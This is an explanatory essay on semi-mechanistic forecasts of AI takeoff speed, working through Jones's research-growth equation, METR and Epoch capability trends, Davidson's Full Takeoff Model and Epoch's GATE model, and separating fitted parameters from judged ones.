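# Semi-mechanistic models of AI takeoff: causal models with fitted parameters, between theory and trend fitting

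## Theory, trends and the models between them

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from partly useful to far beyond human ability. Some forecasters expect it to last months and others expect decades. They can disagree this widely while looking at the same systems because the answer depends on a feedback loop that has only begun. AI systems help with the research that produces better AI systems, and the better systems may then help more.

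Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that a fast takeoff would make AI's abilities grow faster relative to safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's capacity to respond. Larger jumps between releases would also remove the chance to learn from the harms of moderately powerful systems, and a developer a few months ahead of a rival could end up very far ahead in capability.

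For a long time, forecasters of AI takeoff either argued from the nature of intelligence and research or measured a trend and extended it. Since the early 2020s, they have also developed semi-mechanistic models, which draw on both approaches.

### Arguments from the nature of intelligence

The theoretical line begins in 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so Good argued that such a machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Ord notes that the argument assumes this step can be repeated, with each machine building its successor.

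Good's argument needs no data, but it doesn't settle whether the next machine is twice as capable or one percent more capable, or whether building it takes a day or ten years. Nearly half a century later, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to name the missing quantity in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He called it returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional intelligence results when a mind puts more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms into making intelligence. High returns would lead to an intelligence explosion, and low returns to a fizzle. Yudkowsky reviewed evidence including human evolution, Moore's law and the progress of chess programs, and found that the interpretation of each was open to long argument.

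### Extending measured trends

Yudkowsky's best-known opponent was the economist Robin Hanson. Their collected debate, which started in late 2008, fills more than 700 pages. Hanson reasoned from the growth of the world economy, which he saw as having passed through a few long phases (foraging, farming, industry), each with a much shorter doubling time than the one before. Another jump of similar size would be dramatic, but Hanson expected it to spread through the whole economy and doubted that one project would pull far ahead of the others.

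Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made this outlook more precise in a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds. He called takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling in four years before it first completes one in a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be much faster than growth of 3 percent a year, at which world output takes about 23 years to double. Christiano argued that takeoff would be slow because, before anyone has an AI with an enormous economic effect, somebody will have a slightly worse AI with a large effect, and people will use it.

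Hanson and Christiano had no good series of measurements for AI itself. The best known such series now is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning, that take people from a second to 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and ran each AI system on the same set. For each system, they fitted an S-shaped curve that relates its chance of success on a task to the logarithm of how long the task takes people. The system's time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50 percent.

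The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the system works for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and that the people used for comparison have little context, like a new hire or a freelancer. The horizon rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for its o3 in 2025, doubling about every 207 days. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated this trend to a horizon of one working month (167 hours), with a central estimate of mid-2029, or around 2027 if the faster trend of 2024 and early 2025 persists.

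Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, built its index to get round another difficulty. A benchmark, meaning a standard set of test problems, stops being informative once the best systems solve nearly all of it, and most benchmarks reach that point within months or a few years. The Epoch Capabilities Index stitches many of them together. Its method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who gave each AI model one number for capability and each benchmark one number for difficulty, and supposed that

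score = S(α × (capability − difficulty))

where S is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 100 percent and α reflects how widely the problems in a benchmark vary in difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. They fitted this to 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and found that the best models had gained about 0.55 units a year, which is roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The public index uses a friendlier scale: according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI ability, it puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

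*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) explains that METR ties ability to human working time, a measure outside the tests, while Epoch uses no outside measure and so can pool many benchmarks, but gets a number that is harder to interpret. The two measures are still correlated, and Ho and colleagues could predict the logarithm of a model's time horizon from its capability score with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

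### What each side finds missing

Theorists object that a trend line leaves out causes, so it can't predict what happens when the causes change. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this about their own forecast, writing that slower growth in computing power could bend the line down and AI systems doing AI research could bend it up. The trend has already shifted on a smaller scale. A line fitted to their data in September 2024 would have been somewhat low for the following year, because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived that autumn. The data also don't determine which curve to extrapolate. METR found that an exponential fits the time horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But it declines to fit an S-curve, which eventually levels off, because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential and tiny differences in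 the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. These problems are tolerable in a forecast for next year but much more serious for takeoff, which is by definition when AI's own research takes over from the earlier causes of progress.

Empiricists answer that a theory with causes but no measurements can be made to support any conclusion its author likes. In the debate, Hanson complained that Yudkowsky relied on abstractions that nobody had tested on the many past cases of growth and invention, whereas economists' concepts had at least earned some trust there. Yudkowsky accepted much of this. In his 2013 report, he proposed that people write their views down as formal return-on-investment curves, so that each side would have to state which versions of its view historical evidence had already ruled out.

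The empiricists' estimates are also uncertain in places. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data and finds that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation tried, while a plausible systematic error in the human timings would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. The growth rate is therefore more certain than the length of the horizons. It is less certain that the trend carries over to actual research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from Epoch's index with those that OpenAI and Google measured on real work inside the companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. In November 2026, METR updated its own measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reported in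 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that the update found continued exponential gains on some abilities and weaker results on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so a feedback loop that runs through research may be weaker than coding scores suggest.

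### The standard equation

In a semi-mechanistic model of takeoff, the modeller represents causes with equations, as the theorists wanted, and then sets the equations' parameters. The modeller estimates some of these from data (fitted parameters) and chooses others because no data determine them (judged parameters). Epidemiologists do much the same when they write an equation for contagion, fit the infection rate to case counts and guess how people will behave next month.

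Most of these models share a core, an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in whole economies. In its application to AI the quantity that grows is algorithmic efficiency, written A, which stands for how little computing power (compute, for short) a developer needs to reach a given capability. If A doubles, a training run that used to need 1,000 chips needs 500. Multiplying physical compute by A gives effective compute, so that 1,000 chips with the improved software count as 2,000 with the old. Jones's equation for the improvement of A is

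dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which A rises. On the right, L is research effort, originally the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) covers duplication of effort. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. With λ = 0.5 they make it only 1.41 times as fast, because they get in each other's way or chase the same ideas. The exponent β (beta) covers the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns speed into a growth rate:

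growth rate of A = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

If β is 0.75, every doubling of A cuts the growth rate a fixed team can sustain to 59 percent of what it was. Economists call exponents like λ and 1−β elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports from earlier studies that the elasticity of progress with respect to existing technology has been well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. A constant number of researchers would therefore deliver slower and slower growth. Jones argues that growth has nonetheless held up because the population, and with it the number of researchers, kept rising.

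A modeller can estimate the returns to research, r, from two growth rates without knowing λ and β separately. This is the ratio λ/β, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If research effort L and efficiency A both grow at constant rates, which economists call a balanced growth path, the rise in L^λ must exactly offset the fall in A^(−β), so A grows λ/β times as fast as L. If research effort had doubled every two years while efficiency doubled every year, r would be 2.

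Takeoff enters when AI systems do the research. The number of AI researchers that a company can run depends on its chips and on how efficiently its software uses them, so the models set

L = C × A

with C the physical compute devoted to research. A good deal hides in this line. It treats all research labour as AI labour of human quality, and it supposes that whatever makes training cheaper makes the AI researchers cheaper to run in the same proportion. Putting it into Jones's equation gives

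dA/dt = δ · (C·A)^λ · A^(1−β) = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A again,

growth rate of A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

Now hold the stock of chips fixed. Then δ · C^λ is a constant, and only A^(λ−β) can change. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and it also uses up the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as A rises; if λ is smaller, growth slows down. Since r is λ/β, progress accelerates only if r exceeds 1. (Ord gives the letter r to the whole exponent 1+λ−β, but the dividing line is the same.)

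Above that line, AI progress speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as chips or human researchers, which is what Cunningham and colleagues mean by self-sustaining acceleration. When better software alone drives it, with the stock of chips fixed, it is usually called a software intelligence explosion. Below the line, machines design better machines, as Good's premise says, but his conclusion fails because progress still dies out. Cunningham and colleagues make this point against Good's word "unquestionably", since they think he overlooks diminishing returns and bottlenecks.

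### How much a small change matters

Suppose that λ = 1, meaning that research effort is not duplicated, and that the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes six months. By the last equation, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it. The table covers three values of β through ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) and twenty (about a millionfold gain).

| β | r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to a millionfold gain |
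|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 0.84 | 2.6 years | 3.0 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 1.19 | 12 years | 82 years |

With β = 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. With β = 1.25, each doubling takes longer than the last. With β = 0.75, each takes about 0.84 times as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into a finite time. Their lengths add up to 1 + 0.84 + 0.71 + … = 1/(1 − 0.84), or about 6.3 times the first doubling time, which is a little over three years here. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes efficiency would really become infinite. The usual interpretation is that some limit missing from the equation would take over first, possibly after an enormous gain. Ord also shows that the sharp boundary at β = 1 depends partly on the choice of a power law, and that other growth equations allow progress faster than any exponential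 without becoming infinite at a finite date.

The three scenarios look almost alike at the start. Two doublings take about 11 months with β = 0.75, 12 months with β = 1 and 13 months with β = 1.25. Nobody measures algorithmic efficiency precisely enough to tell these apart, so the first year of automated research would provide little evidence about which scenario was happening.

Estimates of past progress have the same problem. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training compute needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 times a year. Ho and colleagues, who define efficiency by scores on their capability scale, estimate a gain of 6 times a year, with estimates for different model families ranging from 1 to 50. For the same growth in research effort, a gain of 6 times a year implies nearly double the value of r that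 2.5 does. That difference is enough to move r from 0.7 to 1.3, and published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

The equation also makes assumptions that r does not capture. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought who has built several of these models, splits the loop into three stages: more capable AI adds research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. The line L = C × A combines the first two stages into one assumption. The step from labour to effort may be the weakest, because researchers also need chips for experiments, and more labour does not supply them. In November 2026 METR published evidence that AI had roughly doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) takes this as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is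 near, but only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate with compute held fixed. Davidson argued that a twofold speed-up rules out the strictest views about how much scarce chips limit progress, but that the shortage could still become a constraint later. Davidson concluded that the explosion "could go either way".

The same equation can thus produce a three-year explosion or 82 years of slow progress, depending on which side of a threshold its exponent falls, and current data barely distinguish the two cases. The modeller still has to choose a value for the exponent, and the forecast will look equally precise whether that value came from a regression or a hunch. Readers of any model built this way need to know which numbers the modeller fitted, which the modeller chose by judgment, and which of them determine the forecast.

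## Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023)

The standard equation describes research that AI has fully automated. Forecasting how long takeoff lasts also requires modelling the earlier period, when AI systems do some of the work and people do the rest. Davidson (2023) built the Full Takeoff Model to do this, and presented it in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

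Davidson asked how many years would pass between the first AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, a cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does, so a plumber's choice of repair counts but the repair itself does not. The report weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that firms would profit from handing the task to AI and could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritized it. There must also be enough chips to run AI in place of everyone who now does the task.

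Davidson admits that the starting point of 20 percent of tasks is fairly arbitrary. One success, such as self-driving cars, might account for 5 percent, and by 50 percent AI might already have transformed the economy. About half of the world's annual output of roughly $100 trillion goes to labour, so 20 percent of tasks is worth about $10 trillion a year. The percentages refer to tasks AI could automate. The blogger Scott Alexander explains in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* that an AI "can automate" a job if it is smart enough in theory, but actual automation depends on what companies do with it.

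### Where the model comes from

Davidson took the endpoint from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, known as Bio Anchors. Cotra estimated how much computation it would have taken to train a human-level AI with the methods of 2020, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Nobody had trained such a system, so Cotra used biological quantities as reference points, such as the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up. Cotra then projected spending on training, the price of computation and algorithmic efficiency forward at steady rates to estimate when the largest training run would pass the requirement. The median estimate was around 2050.

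In Cotra's projection, AI contributes nothing to its own progress before it crosses that threshold. Davidson wanted to cover the years before then, so he used a growth model that economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published in 2017. In their model, production consists of many tasks, which machines take over one after another. The tasks complement each other, so the ones that machines can't yet do limit total output.

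*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson's post about the report, describes two main changes to Bio Anchors. Hardware and software progress now respond to research spending, and AI speeds up both before it reaches human level. With the same distribution of training requirements, these and some smaller changes moved the median date of human-level AI from 2053 to 2043. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Epoch AI's later model, *GATE* (2025), also uses the Bio Anchors method to set its training requirement.

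### How the model runs

Epoch AI wrote the code for the Full Takeoff Model too. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduced a website where anyone can change a parameter and watch the forecast move. The simulation advances in small time steps. At each step it computes

effective compute in the largest training run = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × A

where A is algorithmic efficiency, as in the standard equation. Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add.

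**Investment buys compute.** Davidson assumes that governments and companies "wake up" to the value of AI once it could automate 6 percent of tasks. From then on, world spending on AI chips grows by about 22 percent a year. The share of those chips used for the largest training run grows by about 75 percent a year, until it reaches a cap of about a tenth of the world's computing power.

In Davidson's model, research improves both hardware (FLOP per dollar) and software (algorithmic efficiency), with separate returns to research, r, for each. For hardware, r falls towards zero as chips approach physical limits.

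Davidson's best guess is that a training run with effective compute of 10^32 FLOP, measured in 2020 methods, produces an AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, and that 10^36 FLOP produces one that can do all of them. The model interpolates between the two. It also checks whether there is enough compute to run copies of the AI, but this is rarely the limit.

**Automation feeds back.** The *Takeoff speeds report* explains this step with a simplified equation. Let H be the number of human researchers, E the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f the share of research tasks that AI does. Then total research input R is

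R = H^(1−f) · E^f

With f = 0, only people matter. With f = 1, R equals E, which is the same substitution that turns the standard equation into a model of automated research. Between these extremes the growth rate of R is a weighted average of the two inputs' growth rates:

growth of R = (1−f) × growth of H + f × growth of E

Davidson expects human effort in software research to grow by 25 percent a year after the wake-up, and effective compute by about 100 percent. AI's contribution therefore overtakes the human one when f passes a fifth, and the loop then matters more than hiring. (Davidson says roughly a quarter, because he compares AI's contribution with the full 25 percent.) More effective compute feeds the loop both by training an AI that can do more tasks and by running more copies on each task that AI already does.

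Chip research needs laboratories as well as thought, so the hardware version adds physical equipment K, with a weight of 0.3:

R = K^0.3 · H^(0.7(1−f)) · E^(0.7f)

World output follows the same pattern with a weight of 0.5 on equipment, and faster economic growth in turn raises spending on chips.

These simple products understate bottlenecks, because a huge E can make up for a small H. Epoch AI's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives the full version as three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each has "constant elasticity of substitution" (CES), which means that one parameter, ρ, controls how well plenty of one input makes up for a shortage of another. With equipment left out, a function of this kind is

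R = [ f · (E/f)^ρ + (1−f) · (H/(1−f))^ρ ]^(1/ρ)

E/f is the AI labour on each automated task and H/(1−f) is the human labour on each remaining one. If AI does half of the tasks, people move to the other half, and each of those tasks gets twice as much human labour. If AI supplies only that much labour to each of its own tasks, R doubles. With unlimited AI labour, R rises to 1/(1−f)^(1−1/ρ) times its original level. Davidson's best guess of ρ = −0.5 (an elasticity of substitution, σ, of about two thirds) makes the exponent 3, so the limit at half automation is eight times the original level. By the same formulas, R rises to between 1.25 and 1.95 times its original level at 20 percent automation and between 4 and 64 times at 75 percent, so most of the acceleration comes near the end of automation.

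### What Davidson fitted and what he judged

The estimate of returns to hardware research rests on the best data. Davidson divided the growth rate of FLOP per dollar by the growth rate of cumulative spending on semiconductor research. For graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, the rates were 28 percent and 5.4 percent, which gives an r of 5.2. The longer record gives 7.1 for 1970 to 2008 and 4.3 for 2008 to 2018, so returns have been falling, but they were well above 1 in every period.

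The software estimate is much less certain. On one image-recognition benchmark, the compute needed for a fixed score halved every 16 months, so efficiency grew by 52 percent a year. For research input, Davidson used Tamay Besiroglu's estimates, which were based on counts of authors on machine learning papers. Spending in computer vision had grown by about 20 percent a year. Together, these growth rates put r at roughly 2.5. Davidson halved this to 1.25, following Cotra, who expected progress towards something nobody has built to be slower than progress on a benchmark that gives researchers quick feedback.

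Davidson halved the fitted value of r by judgment, and this matters because the result, 1.25, is close to 1, the level above which better software alone can keep progress accelerating. Besiroglu estimated that input to language processing grew by 36 percent. If Davidson had divided by that figure instead, combining one field's efficiency growth with another's input growth, r would have been 1.4 before the halving and 0.7 after it. His simulations allow r to range from 0.8 to 5.

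Davidson had no data to fit for investment after the wake-up, because the wake-up hasn't happened, so he reasoned from analogies. Munitions output in the Second World War grew by 20 to 45 percent a year in most of the countries he looked at, and a chip factory takes two to five years to build. The *Takeoff speeds report* calls such numbers "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

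The two thresholds are also judgments. Davidson set the upper one at 10^36 FLOP, ten times Cotra's median, because Cotra's target was slightly easier than full automation. As of mid-2022, the largest known training run had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The distance between the thresholds is the effective-compute gap, which Davidson calls the effective FLOP gap. It measures how much more effective compute it takes to train an AI that can do everything than one that can do a fifth of it. Davidson collected several kinds of evidence and weighted them by hand:

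- GPT-3 took roughly 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2. Davidson guessed, from using both, that going from 20 percent of tasks to all of them would take two more improvements of that size, or about five orders of magnitude (factors of ten).
- Extrapolations of language-model scores suggested that models would master some benchmarks about four orders of magnitude of compute before others. Jobs vary more than benchmarks do, so the true spread is probably wider.
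- Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains. If that difference is enough to cross the gap, the gap is one or two orders of magnitude.
- Among people, a 10 percent larger brain goes with about five more IQ points. Stretched very far, this implies that a tenfold larger brain would gain over 100 points, and again that the gap is one or two orders of magnitude.
- Firms find it awkward to automate part of a job. AI may therefore do little of the work until it is nearly able to do all of it, which narrows the gap.

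The brain comparisons treat intelligence as one scale, but computers are far ahead of people at some tasks and far behind at others, which would let AI take over a fifth of the work long before the rest. Davidson settled on a gap of four orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000, and considered anything from one to eight plausible.

### One run by hand

The length of takeoff is roughly the gap divided by the speed at which effective compute grows. Without automation, chip spending grows by 22 percent a year, software by 31 percent and FLOP per dollar by about 23 percent (a doubling every three years), for a total of 76 percent. These are continuous rates, so dividing the total by 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, gives about 0.33 orders of magnitude per year, which rises to 0.4 as the extra hardware research takes effect. The speed is nearer 0.7 while the largest training run is also taking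 a growing share of the world's chips. Davidson uses an average of 0.5, and at that speed four orders of magnitude take eight years.

To include the feedback, we can assume that the share of tasks AI can do rises evenly from 20 to 100 percent across the gap, and that automating a share f multiplies the speed of all progress by 1/(1−f), the smallest gain in the CES calculation above.

| Part of the gap | Share of tasks automated, at the midpoint | Speed-up | Years without feedback | Years with feedback |
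|---|---|---|---|---|
| First factor of ten | 30% | 1.4 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Second | 50% | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Third | 70% | 3.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Fourth | 90% | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Whole gap | | | 8 | 3.2 |

The feedback shortens takeoff by a factor of 2.5, and the first 20 percentage points or so of further automation take up half of the remaining time. This rough calculation overstates the speedup by assuming that chip-buying accelerates as much as research, and understates it by using the smallest possible gain from automation. It also ignores that ideas get harder to find. Even so, Davidson's simulation gives nearly the same ratio. With human investment alone and more realistic delays, such as the lag before new research spending adds much to the cumulative total, the simulated takeoff lasts 12 years, compared with 5 years with automation.

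The result depends heavily on the size of the gap. At the same average speed, a gap of one order of magnitude gives a takeoff of 0.8 years, and a gap of eight gives 6.4 years.

### The spread of forecasts

Davidson and Epoch AI then ran 10,000 simulations, drawing each parameter from a range between a conservative and an aggressive value. They redrew whenever a draw implied that AI could already automate more than 1 percent of the economy or 5 percent of research, which was plainly false at the time. This removed many of the wide gaps and lowered the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude. Some draws also made AI research easier to automate than the rest of the economy. Together, these changes cut the median takeoff from five years to about three.

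| Years from 20% to 100% of tasks | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations, median requirement 10^36 FLOP | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Simulations, median requirement about 10^31 FLOP | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| Davidson's own view | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |

All of these figures assume that full automation arrives before 2100. Epoch AI's description of the model reports a slightly longer median of 3.6 years. Its results page, *Monte Carlo analysis*, gives an 89 percent chance of full automation by 2100 and a 74 percent chance of a slow takeoff. "Slow" is used in Christiano's sense, which concerns how fast world output doubles, so AI can still go from doing a fifth of all cognitive work to doing all of it within four years in a slow takeoff.

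Davidson's own distribution is wider than the simulated one because he adjusted it by eye for things the model omits. A sudden jump in capability could carry AI across even a wide gap, so he added about ten percentage points to the probability of a takeoff of under a year. The model also leaves out the time companies need to put AI to work and to gather training data, so he lengthened takeoff in general by about 30 percent.

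Davidson tested which inputs matter by moving each from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others at their best guesses. These seven changed the length of takeoff most, in order.

| | Input | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Effective compute needed for full automation | Judged, from Bio Anchors |
| 2 | Effective-compute gap | Judged, from brains and language models |
| 3 | How much research suffers when more people work in parallel (λ) | Judged; growth data fix only the ratio λ/β |
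| 4 | Returns to software research | Fitted, then halved |
| 5 | How much easier AI research is to automate than other work | Judged |
| 6 | How strongly unautomated tasks hold back research (ρ) | Judged |
| 7 | How far longer thinking can replace training compute | Judged |

Only one of the seven inputs comes from a fit, and Davidson altered that one by hand. The returns to hardware research, which have the longest record, aren't on the list. Epoch AI calls the analysis "superficial", and because it changes one input at a time, it misses cases where two inputs reinforce each other. But the ranking is so lopsided that a better method would be unlikely to reverse it.

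The requirement for full automation comes first because it affects both the size of the gap and how fast AI crosses it. It caps the gap because the 20 percent threshold has to lie somewhere between the best existing AI and full automation. It affects speed because, if full automation is easy, AI reaches the 20 percent mark while the largest training run still uses a tiny share of the world's chips. A developer can then make fast progress by taking a larger share. Davidson imagines one company buying most of a year's output from Nvidia or the chipmaker TSMC and training a model with 100 times the compute of any before it. Larger training runs today would therefore make a sudden takeoff later less likely, because they would leave less room for such a leap. He doesn't recommend them, since they might also bring the wake-up forward by years.

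### Conclusions meant to outlast the model

Davidson wrote the later post partly for readers who reject measuring progress in compute, and set out the conclusions he thinks they should accept anyway.

Davidson thinks AI progress will probably be continuous but argues that it could still be fast, and gives a 15 percent chance that takeoff lasts under a year without any sudden jump. Much of the earlier debate had treated a smooth takeoff as a slow one, and Christiano's 2018 essay argued that takeoff would be both. Davidson also puts about 40 percent on takeoff lasting more than five years, because AI's strengths are so uneven. Machines have perhaps already taken over more than 80 percent of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most people farmed, using methods that are far from able to do the rest.

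A takeoff of more than ten years is unlikely if human-level AI is within reach. Davidson estimates that AI in 2023 could not readily do even 1 percent of tasks, so it was still some way from the 20 percent mark where takeoff begins. If another decade of very fast progress after that mark still isn't enough for full automation, full automation must be extremely difficult. Davidson estimates that in this case it would require 10^38 FLOP or more with 2020 methods.

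For a given difficulty of full automation, a slower takeoff also makes full automation arrive sooner, because useful AI comes earlier and has longer to help with research. In Davidson's experiments with the model, making takeoff two years shorter delayed full automation by three years.

Davidson expects less than a year between AI that matches professionals at every cognitive task and AI that far surpasses them, because so much AI labour would be available for research. If AI stays under human direction, its effects on the economy should lag well behind its abilities, taking perhaps ten years to spread from 20 percent of tasks to nearly all. If it doesn't, the effects could arrive all at once.

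Some of these conclusions depend on the model more than others. The arguments that continuous progress can be steep and that a slower takeoff goes with an earlier endpoint don't require equations. But the figure of 10^38 FLOP and the exchange of two years for three came from the simulation, and the forecast of under a year to superhuman AI depends on software returns holding up once machines do the research.

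### Thresholds without data

The obvious objection to the Full Takeoff Model is that its two most influential inputs describe things nobody has seen. No AI in 2023 could do 20 percent of cognitive work, let alone all of it, so modellers had no data to fit the curve from effective compute to automated tasks. Comparisons with chimpanzees and IQ scores don't supply that data, because they measure something else. Users of the website can therefore shorten or lengthen the takeoff by changing the gap in effective compute between those two levels of automation, without contradicting any measurement. The model's economics is careful, but these inputs have no comparable support.

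Davidson concedes most of this. He calls the spread of tasks over compute "a hugely important and uncertain input" and the way the model fills in the middle of the curve "pretty hacky". In the later post, he warns that his probabilities are not robust and that he will probably find them unreasonable in hindsight.

Davidson defends the model by arguing that anyone with an opinion about takeoff already holds a view on these quantities, and a model at least makes that view explicit. He presents the work as a numerical version of Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which had asked for return curves that people could compare with evidence. The simulations use wide parameter ranges so that the results reflect the uncertainty. The known limits of existing AI rule out draws in which AI should already have automated a visible part of the economy.

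This defence justifies building the model better than it justifies the three-year median. Sampling a guessed parameter from a wide range reflects the uncertainty, but the median result still depends on where the modeller centred the range. Lowering the median training requirement from 10^36 to about 10^31 FLOP, for example, cut the median takeoff by more than a third. The conditional results are better supported. If the gap is about four orders of magnitude and software returns are a little above 1, the model implies a takeoff of a few years. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to dispute one of those premises or one of the equations.

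Observation could in principle determine the thresholds, since AI has to be able to do 1 percent and then 5 percent of tasks before it can do 20 percent. But Davidson's measure counts the tasks AI could do within a year of effort, while revenue and employment figures reflect what firms have actually done with it. The *Takeoff speeds report* acknowledges that nobody can yet directly measure what AI could do.

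## Epoch AI's GATE model (2025)

Davidson had to guess how fast spending on chips would grow once governments and companies recognized AI's importance. In March 2025 Epoch AI, which had written the code for Davidson's model, released the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE), which calculates this spending. Economists call a quantity endogenous when a model calculates it instead of taking it as given. In GATE, a simulated planner anticipates the value of automation and decides each year how much of the world's output to invest in AI.

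The model is a loop in which money buys effective compute, effective compute automates tasks, automation raises world output, and the planner spends part of that output on more effective compute.

### From dollars to digital workers

In *GATE*, research improves chips and algorithms according to the standard equation, with two changes. The research input is money rather than human or AI researchers, and progress slows to zero as efficiency nears a ceiling, which for software is 10,000 times the 2025 level by default. Better software improves every chip already installed, while better hardware improves only chips bought afterwards. Chips cost more when bought faster, and by default they cost ten times the usual price when bought at a rate that would double the stock in a year.

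The automation part follows Davidson's idea that larger training runs produce AI that can do more tasks, though here the tasks include physical work. AI can do a tenth of them at the start. That share, f, stays put until effective compute C passes a threshold C₀, and then rises in a straight line against the logarithm of C:

f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C − log C₀) / (log T − log C₀)

T, the compute needed for full automation, is 10^36.5 FLOP by default. The other defaults imply that C₀ is about 10^30.6, so each further tenfold increase in compute automates another 15 percent of all tasks.

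C includes a bonus for longer thinking, which reduces the training needed to reach the threshold. An AI may use up to 100,000 times more computation on a task than the minimum, and the full increase counts as about 300 times more training. New automation can therefore begin once the largest training run reaches roughly 10^28 FLOP. The paper estimates that the AI chips available in early 2025 could do about that much computation in a year.

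GATE splits compute between training AI and running what the paper calls digital workers. The number of digital workers on a task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute needed to match one person. Matching a person for a year takes 10^15 FLOP on the easiest task, a figure based on early software for reading handwritten digits, and 10^24 FLOP on the hardest, based on estimates for the human brain.

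In GATE, digital workers substitute perfectly for people on an automated task, but tasks substitute poorly for one another. The model combines tasks with the same kind of CES function as the Full Takeoff Model, with ρ = −0.65 (σ = 0.61). If AI supplied unlimited labour on 30 percent of tasks and people moved to the rest, total effective labour would be at most 2.5 times what people alone supply. The limit is 5.8 times with 50 percent of tasks automated and about 345 times with 90 percent. Output depends on this labour and on ordinary capital, while all technology outside AI stays fixed.

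Economists call this kind of growth semi-endogenous. Research drives it, but ideas get harder to find, so it lasts only while the inputs keep growing. In the default settings, the human workforce grows by 0.25 percent a year, while the digital workforce grows as fast as the planner can pay for chips. Nearly all of GATE's growth therefore comes from the digital workforce.

### A planner who knows the future

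Each year the planner divides world output among consumption, chips, ordinary capital, hardware research and software research. It also divides effective compute between training AI and running it. The goal is the highest total of

welfare = u(c₁) + d·u(c₂) + d²·u(c₃) + …, with u(c) = (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1−η)

where c is consumption per person in each year. The factor d is about 0.95, so next year's welfare counts about 5 percent less than this year's. With η at 1.45, each doubling of consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar by 63 percent. No formula gives the best plan directly. The program starts from a guess and improves it in small steps, a method known as gradient descent. A plan has five free choices a year for 160 years, or 800 numbers.

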